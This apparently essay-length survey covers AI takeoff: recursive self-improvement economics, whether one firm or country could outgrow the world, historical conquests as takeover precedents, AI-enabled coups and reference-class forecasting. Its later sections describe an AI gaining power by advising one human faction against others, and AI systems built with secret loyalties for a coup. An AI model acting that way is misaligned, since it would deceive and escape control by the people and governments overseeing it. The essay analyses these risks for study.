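where A is the efficiency of AI algorithms, L is research effort, λ is the same measure of diminishing returns to extra workers as before, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, doubling the efficiency of its algorithms also doubles the research effort. Growth then speeds up if r = λ/β is greater than 1, and slows down if it is less.

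Suppose λ is 0.6 and the first doubling of efficiency takes four months. If r is 1.2, each later doubling takes 7% less time than the previous one, and ten doublings take 30 months. If r is 0.8, each takes 11% longer, and ten doublings take 67 months. If the pace didn't change, ten doublings would take 40 months. So r can be above 1, the "explosive" side, without progress speeding up dramatically for a couple of years.

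In March 2025 Forethought argued that r may well exceed 1, so that feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research. In a later Forethought report, Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimated a 60% chance that this would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) presents estimates of r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models that range from below 1 to above 1. Ho and Whitfill warn that these estimates rely on very imperfect measures of research effort and progress, and they think researchers should run experiments to address this.

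The most careful attempt so far comes from nine economists. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI could keep accelerating with no growth in human researchers or training compute. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × gain in research effort from better AI × gain in AI capability from better algorithms > 1

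They set the return to research at 1, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency had both been roughly tripling each year. They measured capability on the ECI, where a tenfold increase in computing power adds about 15 points to a model's score. They assumed that better algorithms help in the same way, so one extra point takes about 15% more efficiency. For the pace to keep rising, each point has to make AI research at least 15% more productive.

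Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual productivity gain at 9% per point. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no clear benefit. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher, and by spring 2026 Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points compounds to 9% per point. Productivity would have had to rise more than ninefold to reach the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

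An average over 16 points can hide a recent change, though. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each of those would have brought a 19% gain, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues also believe that the gain per point has been rising.

The threshold is also uncertain. One estimate they cite puts progress in algorithms at tenfold a year instead of threefold. With that figure and no other changes, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, and AI research would already be accelerating itself. But research effort may also have grown faster than they assumed, which would mean a lower return to research and a higher threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

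Cunningham and his co-authors call the calibration in METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026) very loose and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. That seems right. The calculation is good evidence that a fourfold gain in engineers' productivity is less decisive than it sounds, but it cannot show which side of the threshold AI research will be on a year from now.

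AI companies are using much more AI in their research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how its staff moved from writing all their code themselves, to copying short pieces from chatbots, to using agents that could write whole files. Its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) highlighted an OpenAI chart in which the daily cost of its median researcher's AI use rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $150 in June and $600 in late August. He guessed that the last jump came when staff gained access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra.

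Lines of code and spending measure what goes into research. A researcher who spends $600 a day on AI presumably finds it useful, but might be running many experiments that lead nowhere. Such experiments are common in AI research even without AI help. According to The Decoder, contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun told METR they had spent most of their time on ideas that did not work.

Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers. Its 2025 models did better than the researchers half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. This is some evidence of progress on a part of research that many people expected to remain human for longer, though Anthropic was evaluating its own models.

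Even a strong feedback effect may not last. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one. If AI makes that process 1,000 times more efficient, the total computing power needed falls by just under half. Progress speeds up while AI improves that process, then stalls. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They think AI is most likely to help with work that researchers can easily check, such as making a finished model run faster.

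Fast progress is also poor evidence that AI is driving it. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models how feedback from AI self-improvement competes with the rising difficulty of research. In its simplest version, more productive human researchers speed up progress without affecting whether it is self-amplifying. The feedback can also become strong enough to make progress self-amplifying before anyone sees an acceleration. If companies share their improvements, AI development as a whole can become self-amplifying even when no single company's research is. Such a takeoff would be closer to Hanson's scenario than to Yudkowsky's.

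Forecasters disagreed widely about takeoff. In August 2025 METR published a survey in which the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, while the median superforecaster, a person with an unusually good forecasting record, gave 8%. In May 2026 Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without human help. Clark's prediction is compatible with the survey's, because an AI could do all the work of building its successor without doing it any faster.

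### Whether automated research would lead to superintelligence

Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that AI gets good at what it can practise, and that AI companies lack the data to let it practise most things. He therefore rejects an assumption behind most forecasts of a fast takeoff, that once AI can do AI research, it will soon become good at everything else. The internet contains a lot of working code, so a model trained on it learns from examples of the task itself. For most other jobs the internet contains only descriptions and advice, and a model can read every biography of every American president without learning how to win an election.

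Reed argues that even if better algorithms let AI learn from far fewer examples, they will not help where there are no examples at all. He also doesn't think that AI researchers in a datacentre could make up for this with simulated practice. They would have no reliable way to tell whether a simulated negotiation or election was realistic, and would end up training their successors to do well on a test. He gives the example of SWE-bench, a set of programming problems. The people who maintain the software would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept, even though programming is one of the easiest kinds of work to check.

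Some of the missing information does not exist yet. Nobody knows what customers will pay for a new product until somebody offers it to them, so no AI, however intelligent, could work it out from existing data. Reed concludes that superintelligence across many fields will come only as companies use AI throughout the economy and learn from the results.

Reed's argument is strongest for skills that depend on how other people react. It is weaker for mathematics and much of engineering, where a computer can check a proof or calculation. People also become competent at unfamiliar work with far less practice than current AI needs, so skill must somehow transfer from one job to another. An AI that could transfer skill as well as a person would still need to be deployed, but it might learn each job in weeks. He doubts that automated researchers could develop such a learner without a varied set of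 real problems to test it on. That is plausible, but a developer with millions of users already has access to a fairly varied set.

In Cunningham and colleagues' model, AI progress can accelerate in the narrow skills that improve algorithms while AI's broader skills and the economy lag behind. They consider this more likely in the near term than acceleration in everything, but they think a narrow system might discover a much more efficient way to learn, which would quickly broaden its abilities.

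If Reed is right, the number of automated AI researchers could rise from thousands to millions without much takeoff outside computing. Capability would also depend on impact, because AI would have to do real jobs badly before it could do them well. Christiano's measure would be a better guide than its critics think, since AI would have to become a visible part of the economy before it became superintelligent.

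## Whether one firm or country could outgrow the rest of the world

Somebody owns or controls each AI system, so a fast takeoff could change who holds power as well as how much AI can do. Nick Bostrom calls the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead in technology or other resources large enough to let its holder dominate the world. People usually imagine a military lead, but Tom Davidson considers an economic one in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). A country outgrows the world if its economy grows faster than everyone else's for so long that it ends up producing nearly all of the world's output, say 99%. It could do this without invading anybody or breaking any international norm. Davidson calls the essay speculative and does not address whether other countries would use force to stop the leader.

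### How a lead could widen

If two economies grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratio between their sizes stays constant. If the American economy is eight times as large as the British one and both grow by 3% a year, it will still be eight times as large in a century. Likewise, a country with 60% of world output would keep that share if it grew at the same rate as the rest of the world.

Davidson thinks AGI could change this once robots can do physical work too. Today a country that gets richer can buy more machines but not many more workers. With AGI and robots, it could spend its output on more labour, which would produce more output to spend on labour again. Growth would then be superexponential, with the growth rate rising over time. Davidson notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

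He illustrates the argument with the equation

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

where Y0 is a country's output at the start, t is time and k is a constant that is the same for every country. On this curve a country's growth rate is k times its current output, so an economy that is 50% larger grows 50% faster. Output would become infinite when t reached 1/(kY0), so a real economy could follow the curve only part of the way to that limit.

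Suppose a leader starts with 60 units of output, and the rest of the world has 40 and trades freely within itself.

| Time passed, as a share of the time to the leader's limit | Leader's output | Rest of the world's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 50% | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 90% | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 99% | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

If the leader's economy is growing by 10% a year at the start, its limit is ten years away. After five years its share has risen by only seven points, which other countries might not find alarming. Most of the change comes in the second five years, as the leader's growth rises from 20% a year to 100% and beyond. To reach a 98% share, its economy has to grow to 100 times its starting size, so the argument fails if growth levels off early. Davidson says output would eventually have to double every couple of years, and he finds it plausible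 that it could one day double in weeks.

### Trade and dependence on other countries

Countries that trade with each other grow more like one large economy than like several small ones. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If the countries that produce the rest traded among themselves, they would grow faster than the United States. By the time they were 90% of the way to their limit, America's share of world output would have fallen below 5%. To outgrow the rest of the world, a country or group of countries must therefore start with more than half of the world's output.

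Davidson thinks the leader in AI might outgrow the rest of the world. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he calculates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. The eightfold rise must apply to the ratio of American output to everyone else's, since eight times a 25% share would be 200%. That ratio would go from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States 73% of world output. But Britain started from a much smaller share, and it is only one case. Davidson's other example doesn't depend on such a large rise, because the United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

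No country makes everything it needs. The Dutch company ASML, for example, builds the machines that print the most advanced chips, and if the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover how to build those machines. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third. The leader would keep its share of world output and could still outgrow the others. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw in order to negotiate terms that preserve its lead. He thinks a leader might accept a few weeks of slower growth in return for lasting dominance.

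The delay would only be that short if growth were already extremely fast. On Davidson's curve, a country whose output falls to a third needs three times as long to reach its limit. The wait would rise from ten years to 30 if the country had been growing by 10% a year, and from five weeks to 15 if it had been growing by 1,000%. The leader therefore has a good reason to put off the break, but as long as it trades freely, its partners grow with it and its share does not rise. It is also an assumption that both sides lose the same proportion of their output. If the leader fell from 60 units to 20 and the rest of the world only from 40 to 30, the rest of the world would outgrow the leader.

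### Copying the leader

Davidson worries most about the objection that other countries can copy the leader's technology. A follower can buy a new product and take it apart instead of having to invent the technology itself. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades partly because they could adopt existing technology. The Chinese developer DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving American training methods. Even OpenAI's announcement of o1 helped competitors, because it included a graph of how the model's performance improved as it used more computing power to answer.

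Forethought's essay adds a reason to expect the new industries to spread anyway. AI that can only think is most valuable when combined with factories, raw materials and human labour, most of which are outside the leading country. American AI companies would compete to advise German manufacturers, who would build the first advanced robots in Germany, and those robots would build the next ones there. To prevent this, the American government would have to ban many sales that make America richer. Davidson can imagine such bans if America and its allies extended their export controls on AI chips in order to outgrow authoritarian countries, or if a small group had seized control of the government. He concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to prevent copying, and he is unsure whether it would make that effort.

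Daniel Kokotajlo disagreed when the two discussed the essay. He argued that people copy at human speed, so copying won't get faster just because the leader does. If AI speeds up the leader's progress 100-fold, a six-month lead is worth 50 years of ordinary progress. Leaks should also become rarer when no human knows the important secrets. He thought even a small country could outgrow the world if it was a few months ahead and nobody attacked or blockaded it.

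Davidson replied that other countries would also have AI, either bought from the leader or a few months behind, and that it would speed up copying. Suppose German engineers would need a year to work out how a new robot is made, and weaker AI lets them work ten times as fast. They finish in about five weeks, but a leader progressing 100 times faster than normal has by then made another ten years' worth of progress, so Germany is still falling behind. If Germany can rent the leader's own AI, it needs less than four days, and the leader makes only a year's worth of progress in that time. The disagreement is therefore largely about who could use the best AI and how long others would have to wait for it. Davidson accepted that a six-month lead might be enough in a very fast takeoff, but pointed out that others could catch up if software improvements ran out while robots and factories still had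 years of growth ahead.

### Splitting up, and resources in space

People might refuse to join a group that plans to outgrow everyone else, because some of its members could later exclude them in the same way. Suppose 100 people each control 1% of the economy, and 51 of them agree to trade only with each other until the other 49 control a negligible share. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25.

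Davidson gives several reasons why people might join anyway. They might use AI to make binding promises, or accept the risk, as people do when they stage coups. He finds two other replies more convincing. A single country has a government that can stop half of it from breaking away, and a shared ideology could hold an alliance together. The first reply is good, but it doesn't apply to alliances. The second is weaker, because the Soviet Union and China fell out within about a decade of becoming communist allies.

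Even a firm or country that outgrew the rest of the world might not stay ahead, because its growth would slow when it reached the limits of technology, and the others would catch up. Davidson therefore considers resources that nobody owns yet, mainly in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. If a country with 90% of world output claimed 90% of the solar system, its share would not rise, but its lead would become permanent. Space would widen the lead only if the first to arrive could take nearly everything, and Davidson doesn't try to settle whether this is possible.

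### A single company

Davidson thinks a company is less likely than a country to outgrow the world, though he finds it surprisingly plausible that one could. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI. It might get one by automating AI research before anyone else, then using its temporary lead to buy most of the world's AI chips, lobby for favourable rules or even sabotage its rivals. It would then control almost all the world's cognitive labour, adjusted for quality.

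Next it would need more than half of the world's physical capital, such as factories, machines and robots. The world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital, so the company could not simply buy its way to a majority. It would have to build equipment that makes more equipment. Davidson generously assumes that it acquires $1 trillion of capital and then has nine months before a competitor's AI catches up. The number of doublings it needs is

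n = log₂(400) ≈ 8.6

which means about one doubling a month.

| Time per doubling | Time to pass $400 trillion | Company's capital after nine months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 8.6 months | $512 trillion |
| 3 months | 2.2 years | $8 trillion |
| 6 months | 4.3 years | $2.8 trillion |
| 1 year | 8.6 years | $1.7 trillion |

Davidson estimated that physical capital would double about once a year just after AGI, so the company would fall far short. The times in the table also assume that nobody else builds anything. If the rest of the world's capital grew by 3% a year, the 8.6 years would become about nine. For comparison, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* finds that the computing power of newly sold AI chips doubles every nine months. That is very fast for physical equipment, and better chip designs account for part of the growth.

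Davidson later added a note to Forethought's essay that made the company's chances look better. He had measured the company's lead from AGI, but decided to measure it from when AI has finished rapidly improving its own software. Until then, a competitor that reached AGI would still have much weaker AI than the leader. The company would therefore have longer to experiment with robots, and cleverer AI to design them. Considering the economics alone, he still thought the company would probably not outgrow the rest of the world. In his discussion with Kokotajlo, he suggested that the most plausible case was a six-month lead, $250 billion of physical capital and a doubling time that started at about a month and kept shrinking. If the doubling time stayed at a month, the company would finish with $16 trillion of physical capital, or 4% of the world's stock.

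Kokotajlo was more confident that a company could succeed. He thought it could sell medicines, software and films, spend the proceeds on materials and labour, and build a robot industry that would soon make the cash unnecessary. Davidson answered that companies with rare skills, such as ASML, could demand a large part of the profits, because they could wait a few months and deal with the runner-up instead. Kokotajlo thought the leader could buy such a company, hire away its staff or pay its suppliers to build the same machines. Davidson expected that to take many months, because ASML's equipment represents years of its suppliers' output. Davidson's reply seems right if the company's lead lasts six months, but much weaker if the company can keep everyone else from catching up for years.

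### What the leading laboratories control now

The leading AI laboratories already have a large share of one important resource, computing power. Epoch AI estimated how much five of them were using at the end of 2025, in Nvidia H100-equivalents. The last column compares this with a rough estimate of 16 million H100-equivalents in operation worldwide.

| Laboratory | Median estimate | 90% interval | Share of world AI computing power |
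|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

Together, the five laboratories have 38% of the world total, which assumes that buyers take three months to install new chips. If they take six, only about 12 million H100-equivalents were running, and the laboratories' share would be 51%. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts their share at probably less than half.

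The leading AI developers have tiny shares of other resources. If their combined revenue were roughly $200 billion a year, it would be about 0.2% of gross world product. Their physical capital is harder to count, but all companies' spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. A year of that spending would equal about 0.25% of the world's $400 trillion capital stock, and the developers would own only part of what it bought.

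OpenAI and Anthropic mainly rent their chips from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026). Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about 25%, though Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* notes that the cloud companies among these owners rent out part of their computing power. Anthropic has also agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre owned by its competitor xAI. The owner of the chips can decline to renew a contract, and might do so if the company renting them seemed about to take over the economy.

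A laboratory also can't devote all its computing power to its own projects. OpenAI used about half of its computing power to serve customers in 2025, which left 5% to 7% of the world's total for its own research and training. If it moved the customers' half to a private project, it would lose the revenue that pays to rent its computing power.

The laboratories' share of computing power could still grow quickly. In Epoch AI's example, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% between them, grow a third faster than the world total, and have about 80% within five years. After that they could grow only as fast as the industry could make chips. For their computing power to keep quadrupling each year, the industry would have to more than double its spending annually, from about $1 trillion. Three doublings would take it to $8 trillion a year, or nearly 8% of today's gross world product.

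But a company that used every AI chip in the world would still need other people's power stations, mines and factories. Its ability to dictate terms to their owners would depend on who could hold out longer. If hospitals, banks and armies relied on its AI, they might give in first, just as a city cannot go long without its electricity company even though electricity is a small part of its residents' spending. A company can therefore have much more power than its share of revenue suggests, and may have less than its share of computing power suggests.

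### Seizing power without a large economy

In Davidson's argument, power comes from economic size, but in some historical cases power came first. At Plassey in 1757, Robert Clive of the East India Company led about 3,000 soldiers, most of them Indian, against some 50,000 under the ruler of Bengal. He had secretly agreed to put Mir Jafar, one of the ruler's commanders, on the throne, and Mir Jafar kept much of the ruler's army out of the battle. Victory brought the company about £2.5 million. By 1765 it had the right to collect Bengal's taxes, which helped pay for a larger army and further conquests.

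Clive succeeded by allying with one side of a local quarrel, and the Spanish conquests in the Americas followed the same pattern on a larger scale. Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* describes how Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, when the Aztec empire had several million people. Cortés took the emperor hostage, but lost control of the capital and escaped with heavy losses. He returned in 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies who wanted to end Aztec rule. Spaniards were only about 1% of the force that took the city. The Spaniards later broke their treaties with these allies and ruled over them too.

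Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca empire with 168 soldiers in 1532, during a civil war and a plague. He captured the emperor, Atahualpa, at a meeting that was supposed to be peaceful. Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires* notes that Atahualpa felt safe because he had about 40,000 men nearby. Kokotajlo's third case is Afonso de Albuquerque, who captured key ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal by 1513. He usually had about 1,000 European soldiers, and his enemies sometimes had more cannons.

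Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can sometimes conquer a large region with only moderately better technology, even if it knows little about the place and its leaders are seriously divided. Cortés's expedition, for example, was illegal, and he had to defeat a Spanish force twice the size of his own that had come to arrest him. Kokotajlo thinks the conquerors' other advantage was strategic and diplomatic skill, which they gained from earlier conquests. He infers that an AI might take over without an astonishing new weapon, perhaps by advising one human faction against the others and gradually becoming the real ruler.

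The main criticism is that disease explains much of the conquerors' success. Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* says that smallpox killed thousands of people in the Aztec capital and contributed as much to the Spanish victory as weapons and strategy did. Kokotajlo replies that smallpox also struck Cortés's allies, and that plague played no part in Afonso's success. This is a fair answer, but Afonso took ports rather than whole empires, so his case supports a weaker conclusion than the cases in which disease mattered.

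Kokotajlo also denies that he picked unusual successes, arguing that few attempts of this kind failed. Some did, including one by Pánfilo de Narváez, who had led the force sent to arrest Cortés. He took about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four survived. The conquests show that a small, poor group can win, but not how often. Governments have also watched AI companies for years, whereas Atahualpa had almost no idea what the Spaniards would do.

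In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe a more modern route, in which a small group uses AI to seize a government. Coup leaders have always needed soldiers to obey and officials to keep working. In August 1991, for example, a coup by hardliners in Moscow collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, a small group might not need these people. Its leaders could openly deploy AI that obeyed only them. Alternatively, developers could build secret loyalties into systems that the army later adopted, or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan a coup.

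A company could matter a great deal without owning half of the world's capital. For example, a laboratory might have only 0.1% of world output, but its systems could run a large country's army. A coup could also be the first step towards outgrowing the rest of the world, because a group that controlled the American government would start with a quarter of world output and could ban the exports that Davidson expects to spread technology.

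### What states can do to stop a firm

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Davidson that a larger economy would not let a country dominate others while nuclear deterrence held. The American economy is about 15 times as large as Russia's and 1,000 times as large as North Korea's, yet America can't dictate to either. Davidson agreed that he had overlooked this, but said a country so far ahead would probably eventually find a way to disable its rivals' nuclear weapons. Until then, it would have outgrown the world without gaining a decisive strategic advantage.

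A company is in a much weaker position than a country, because it has no nuclear weapons and operates on some government's territory. That government can arrest its managers, seize its buildings or cut off its power. Data centres are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. OpenAI's used 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough for about 1.5 million American homes. Governments can also act quickly. President Truman ordered the seizure of most of America's steel mills in April 1952 to prevent a strike, though the Supreme Court made him return them within two months. In 2026 the American government restricted access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

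Ordinary competition law is much slower. The American government sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, and a judge ordered remedies in September 2025. In those five years, a company whose capital started at $1 trillion and doubled annually would reach about $32 trillion, or 8% of today's world stock, so there would still be time to act. If its capital doubled every month, the company would overtake the rest of the world within a year.

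A government may also be reluctant to stop a company it profits from. From 1767 the East India Company paid the British Treasury £400,000 a year, and many members of Parliament owned its shares. Parliament began to regulate the company in 1773 but didn't take over its rule of India until 1858, a century after the Battle of Plassey. Forethought's essay predicts that an AI company would try something similar by lobbying hard and making the government rely on its services. But officials would have strong security reasons to intervene once the company's factories could make weapons in large numbers.

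States are therefore likely to stop a company trying to outgrow the world alone, unless physical capital grows extraordinarily fast. They offer much less protection if the company's partners include the people who run the state. *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends that developers train AI to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders check it for secret loyalties, and give several branches of government access to capable systems, so that no single office has the best AI to itself.

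## Choosing a reference class, and how much the choice decides

Anyone who uses firms, species or inventions as a precedent for AI has to decide which past cases to count. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. One case belongs to many classes, the classes have different track records, and those records don't show which class to use.

Suppose a life insurer wants to estimate how long Maria, who is 50, will live. The average 50-year-old woman in her country lives to 84. The average 50-year-old smoker lives to 76, and the average 50-year-old whose parents both passed 90 lives to 88. Maria belongs to all three groups, and their averages are all correct but differ by up to 12 years. The insurer could look only at 50-year-old women who smoke and have long-lived parents, but it has records of just six, five of whom are still alive, and matching more of Maria's traits would eventually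 leave only Maria.

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the main definitions of probability all have their own versions of this problem, although philosophers usually treat it as a problem for people who define probability as frequency. He includes the view that a probability is a degree of belief. An insurer who is "60% confident" that Maria will reach 80 still has to decide which records should shape that confidence. Devanesan (2023), in *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, makes the same point about medicine, where the real difficulty is deciding which objective facts should constrain a judgment about one patient.

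In practice, the insurer can narrow the choice by checking which way of grouping its past customers would have best predicted when they died. Nobody can do this for AGI, because there are no past cases to check against.

### Freitas-Groff's six classes

In a 2023 study, Freitas-Groff looked for reference classes that might help estimate how likely superhuman AI is to cause human extinction by 2070, and what share of the resources now available to humans it will control. The table gives his weighted average for each class over the first 50 years of superhuman AI.

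| Class | What he measured | Chance of extinction | Share of resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly dominant species | Species lost after humans arrived; land and biomass under human control | 6.7% | 6% |
| Governments and corporations | Their shares of assets, spending, jobs and citizens | | 20% |
| Past inventions | How often threatening or promising inventions killed everyone or transformed the world | 3.9% | 14% |
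| Known extinction risks | Estimates for asteroids, exploding stars, biological attacks and similar threats | 0.005% | |
| Existing AI | Deaths in reported incidents; forecasts of automation | 0.07% | 31% |
| Product defects | Recalls of cars, drugs and meat | 2.3% | |

He gave the most weight to new species, then to known extinction risks, and much less to the rest. Within each class he reduced the weight of measures that largely repeated each other. The chance of extinction ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, and AI's share of resources from 5% to 60%, depending on how he combined and interpreted the classes. He calls these figures priors, meaning starting points that a forecaster should adjust in light of other evidence.

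The 14% resource figure for past inventions is the chance that a major invention transforms the world, which Freitas-Groff uses as a substitute for a share of resources. The 31% figure for existing AI is below its stated range, which starts at 34%, so it must contain an error or an unexplained adjustment.

In the discussion of his study, Freitas-Groff explains that "5% to 60%" is an estimate of how much of the value of civilisation's future will depend on what AI systems do. It is not the chance that people lose control, because people could still be telling the systems what to do. His own rough guess was that AI would erode human autonomy over about 10% of our future.

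### How he got the numbers

For new species, he started with what happened to large animals, such as mammoths, after humans reached their part of the world. About half of these species died out. If AI is to us as humans were to them, that suggests a 50% chance of human extinction. But as far as he knew, no other ape had caused extinctions like this, so he also calculated the average for wider classes.

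| Class of new arrival | Species in the class | Large animal species lost per arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 1 | 50% |
| Great apes | 8 | 6.25% |
| Primates | 450 | 0.11% |

All three rows use the same extinctions, so the estimate falls 450-fold only because the class of "intelligent species" gets wider. The number of extinct species also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. They all disappeared after the arrival of one species, so the class contains a single case of an intelligent newcomer causing mass extinction.

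The choice of measure matters as much for resources. Humans use about 50% of the world's land but only 15% of its surface, since most of the surface is water. Humans and their domesticated species make up 4% of animal biomass and 0.016% of all biomass.

Freitas-Groff's range for organisations, 4.7% to 50%, comes from halving two figures, the 9.4% of the world's assets that governments own and the 99.9% of people who are citizens of a state. He halved them because he gave equal weight to two assumptions about speed. Under the first, AI gains resources as slowly as human organisations did, so it gains almost nothing in its first decades. Under the second, it gains them as fast as its computing power allows and finishes within those decades.

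The 99.9% figure shows why it is hard to separate what belongs to a group from what belongs to its members. A state can tax and conscript its citizens, but it does not control everything they own or do. Corporations hold 54% or 63% of global assets, depending on how he counts, but shareholders own those corporations. If a pension fund owns a factory through a company, the factory could count as the company's, the fund's or the pensioners'. He also notes that people give resources to organisations willingly, which they might not do with AI.

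No past invention has killed everyone, so the extinction rate for inventions is zero. To avoid concluding that the risk is zero, he used a standard formula that starts from an assumption and updates it with the record:

estimated risk = (k + ½) / (n + 1)

where n is the number of threatening inventions and k is the number that caused extinction. With k at zero, nine inventions give an estimate of 5%, and 81 give 0.6%. These are roughly his own figures, the higher one for broad categories of invention and the lower one for individual inventions. So if someone splits "weapons" into gunpowder, poison gas and missiles, AI looks safer. The starting assumption matters too. Another common choice replaces the formula with (k + 1) / (n + 2), which raises the estimate for nine inventions from 5% to 9%. And if an invention had killed everyone, nobody would be here to count it.

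The reference classes based on existing AI and on product defects are even weaker. Freitas-Groff tried to estimate the chance of an AI incident that kills 8 billion people from at most a few dozen incidents in which AI systems had killed people. None of the statistical distributions he tried fitted the data. For defects, he had to decide which faults in a car or a drug resemble a catastrophe, and the rate depends on that choice. In one study of new drugs, about 1.4% left the market for safety reasons, while 32% had some safety problem after approval.

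### How much depends on the class

Freitas-Groff trusts two reference classes most, new species and known extinction risks, but their estimates of the probability of extinction differ by a factor of about 1,200. The starting estimate would be 1 in 15 using only new species and about 1 in 18,500 using only known extinction risks.

The method of averaging matters almost as much as the choice of reference class. The ordinary average of 10% and 0.001% is about 5%, while the geometric average, which multiplies the odds and takes the square root, is about 0.1%. Across all his classes, Freitas-Groff finds a chance of extinction of about 4% with the ordinary average and 0.03% with the geometric average.

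Later evidence will not necessarily close this gap. He recommends adjusting a prior by multiplying its odds by the strength of new evidence. Suppose two forecasters both accept an argument that multiplies the odds of extinction by ten. The one who started at 4% moves to 29%, and the one who started at 0.03% moves to 0.3%. Their estimates still differ by a factor of nearly 100.

A better reference class is hard to find. A reader of Freitas-Groff's study suggested that humanity's position resembles that of other human species when *Homo sapiens* appeared, since they competed with us for the same resources more directly than mammoths did. Freitas-Groff found about 18 species in our genus, of which perhaps one, the Neanderthals, died out partly because of us. That gives a rate of about 6%, close to his average for new species. But he thought the rate was too uncertain to use, because the best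 paper he found attributed most of the extinctions to climate change, and some of the other species interbred with ours.

Of Freitas-Groff's reference classes, only the die-off of large animals gives a chance of extinction well above one half, and only when he counts genera (groups of related species), 67% of which were lost. Somebody who thinks AI will probably kill everyone therefore needs either that precedent or an argument that does not rely on precedents. Freitas-Groff's own estimates were higher than his priors for both extinction and control of resources.

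### Reference class tennis

Eliezer Yudkowsky has objected to this kind of forecasting for two decades. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (2005), an email exchange with Robin Hanson, he argued that an outside view needs past cases that are nearly interchangeable with the new one, and he thought no such cases existed for the arrival of AI. He also rejected analogies as a substitute, because people tend to pick them after deciding what the answer should be.

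Hanson proposed a class of events that somebody had predicted and described as unlike anything before. He suggested finding out how often the predicted events happened and how long they took. Yudkowsky replied that Hanson must have had a good idea of what this class would show when he chose it, and asked why he shouldn't use predictions about technology, or predictions by people whose names end in N. In a reply under the same title, Hanson (2005) accepted that choosing data for the result it gives can cause bias. But he thought the inside view was so often bad that even a crude outside view was usually a big improvement, just as simple linear formulas often beat expert intuition even though the world isn't linear.

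Yudkowsky's *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* calls this problem "reference class tennis". One blogger had put the singularity, an explosive rise in machine intelligence, in the class of beliefs in a coming new world. He said such beliefs had never come true, which would imply that nothing will happen. Hanson put it in the class of great accelerations in growth, such as farming and industry, which would imply that the whole economy will speed up. Yudkowsky said that if he had to pick a class, he would choose the origin of life and the arrival of human design, which would imply that something will happen for which economic history is no guide. Whichever prediction comes true, its supporters can say afterwards that they chose the right class.

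Yudkowsky accepts the outside view where it has a good record. If a student planned to finish each of three essays more than a week early but handed them in a day or two before the deadline, we should expect the next one a day or two before the deadline too, whatever the student plans. Yudkowsky compares this to drawing another ball from a barrel that has already produced many similar balls. He complains that people use the success of such forecasts to end arguments about AI, even though there are no similar past cases to forecast from. Once they say "outside view", anyone who goes on to discuss how AI works seems to be making excuses.

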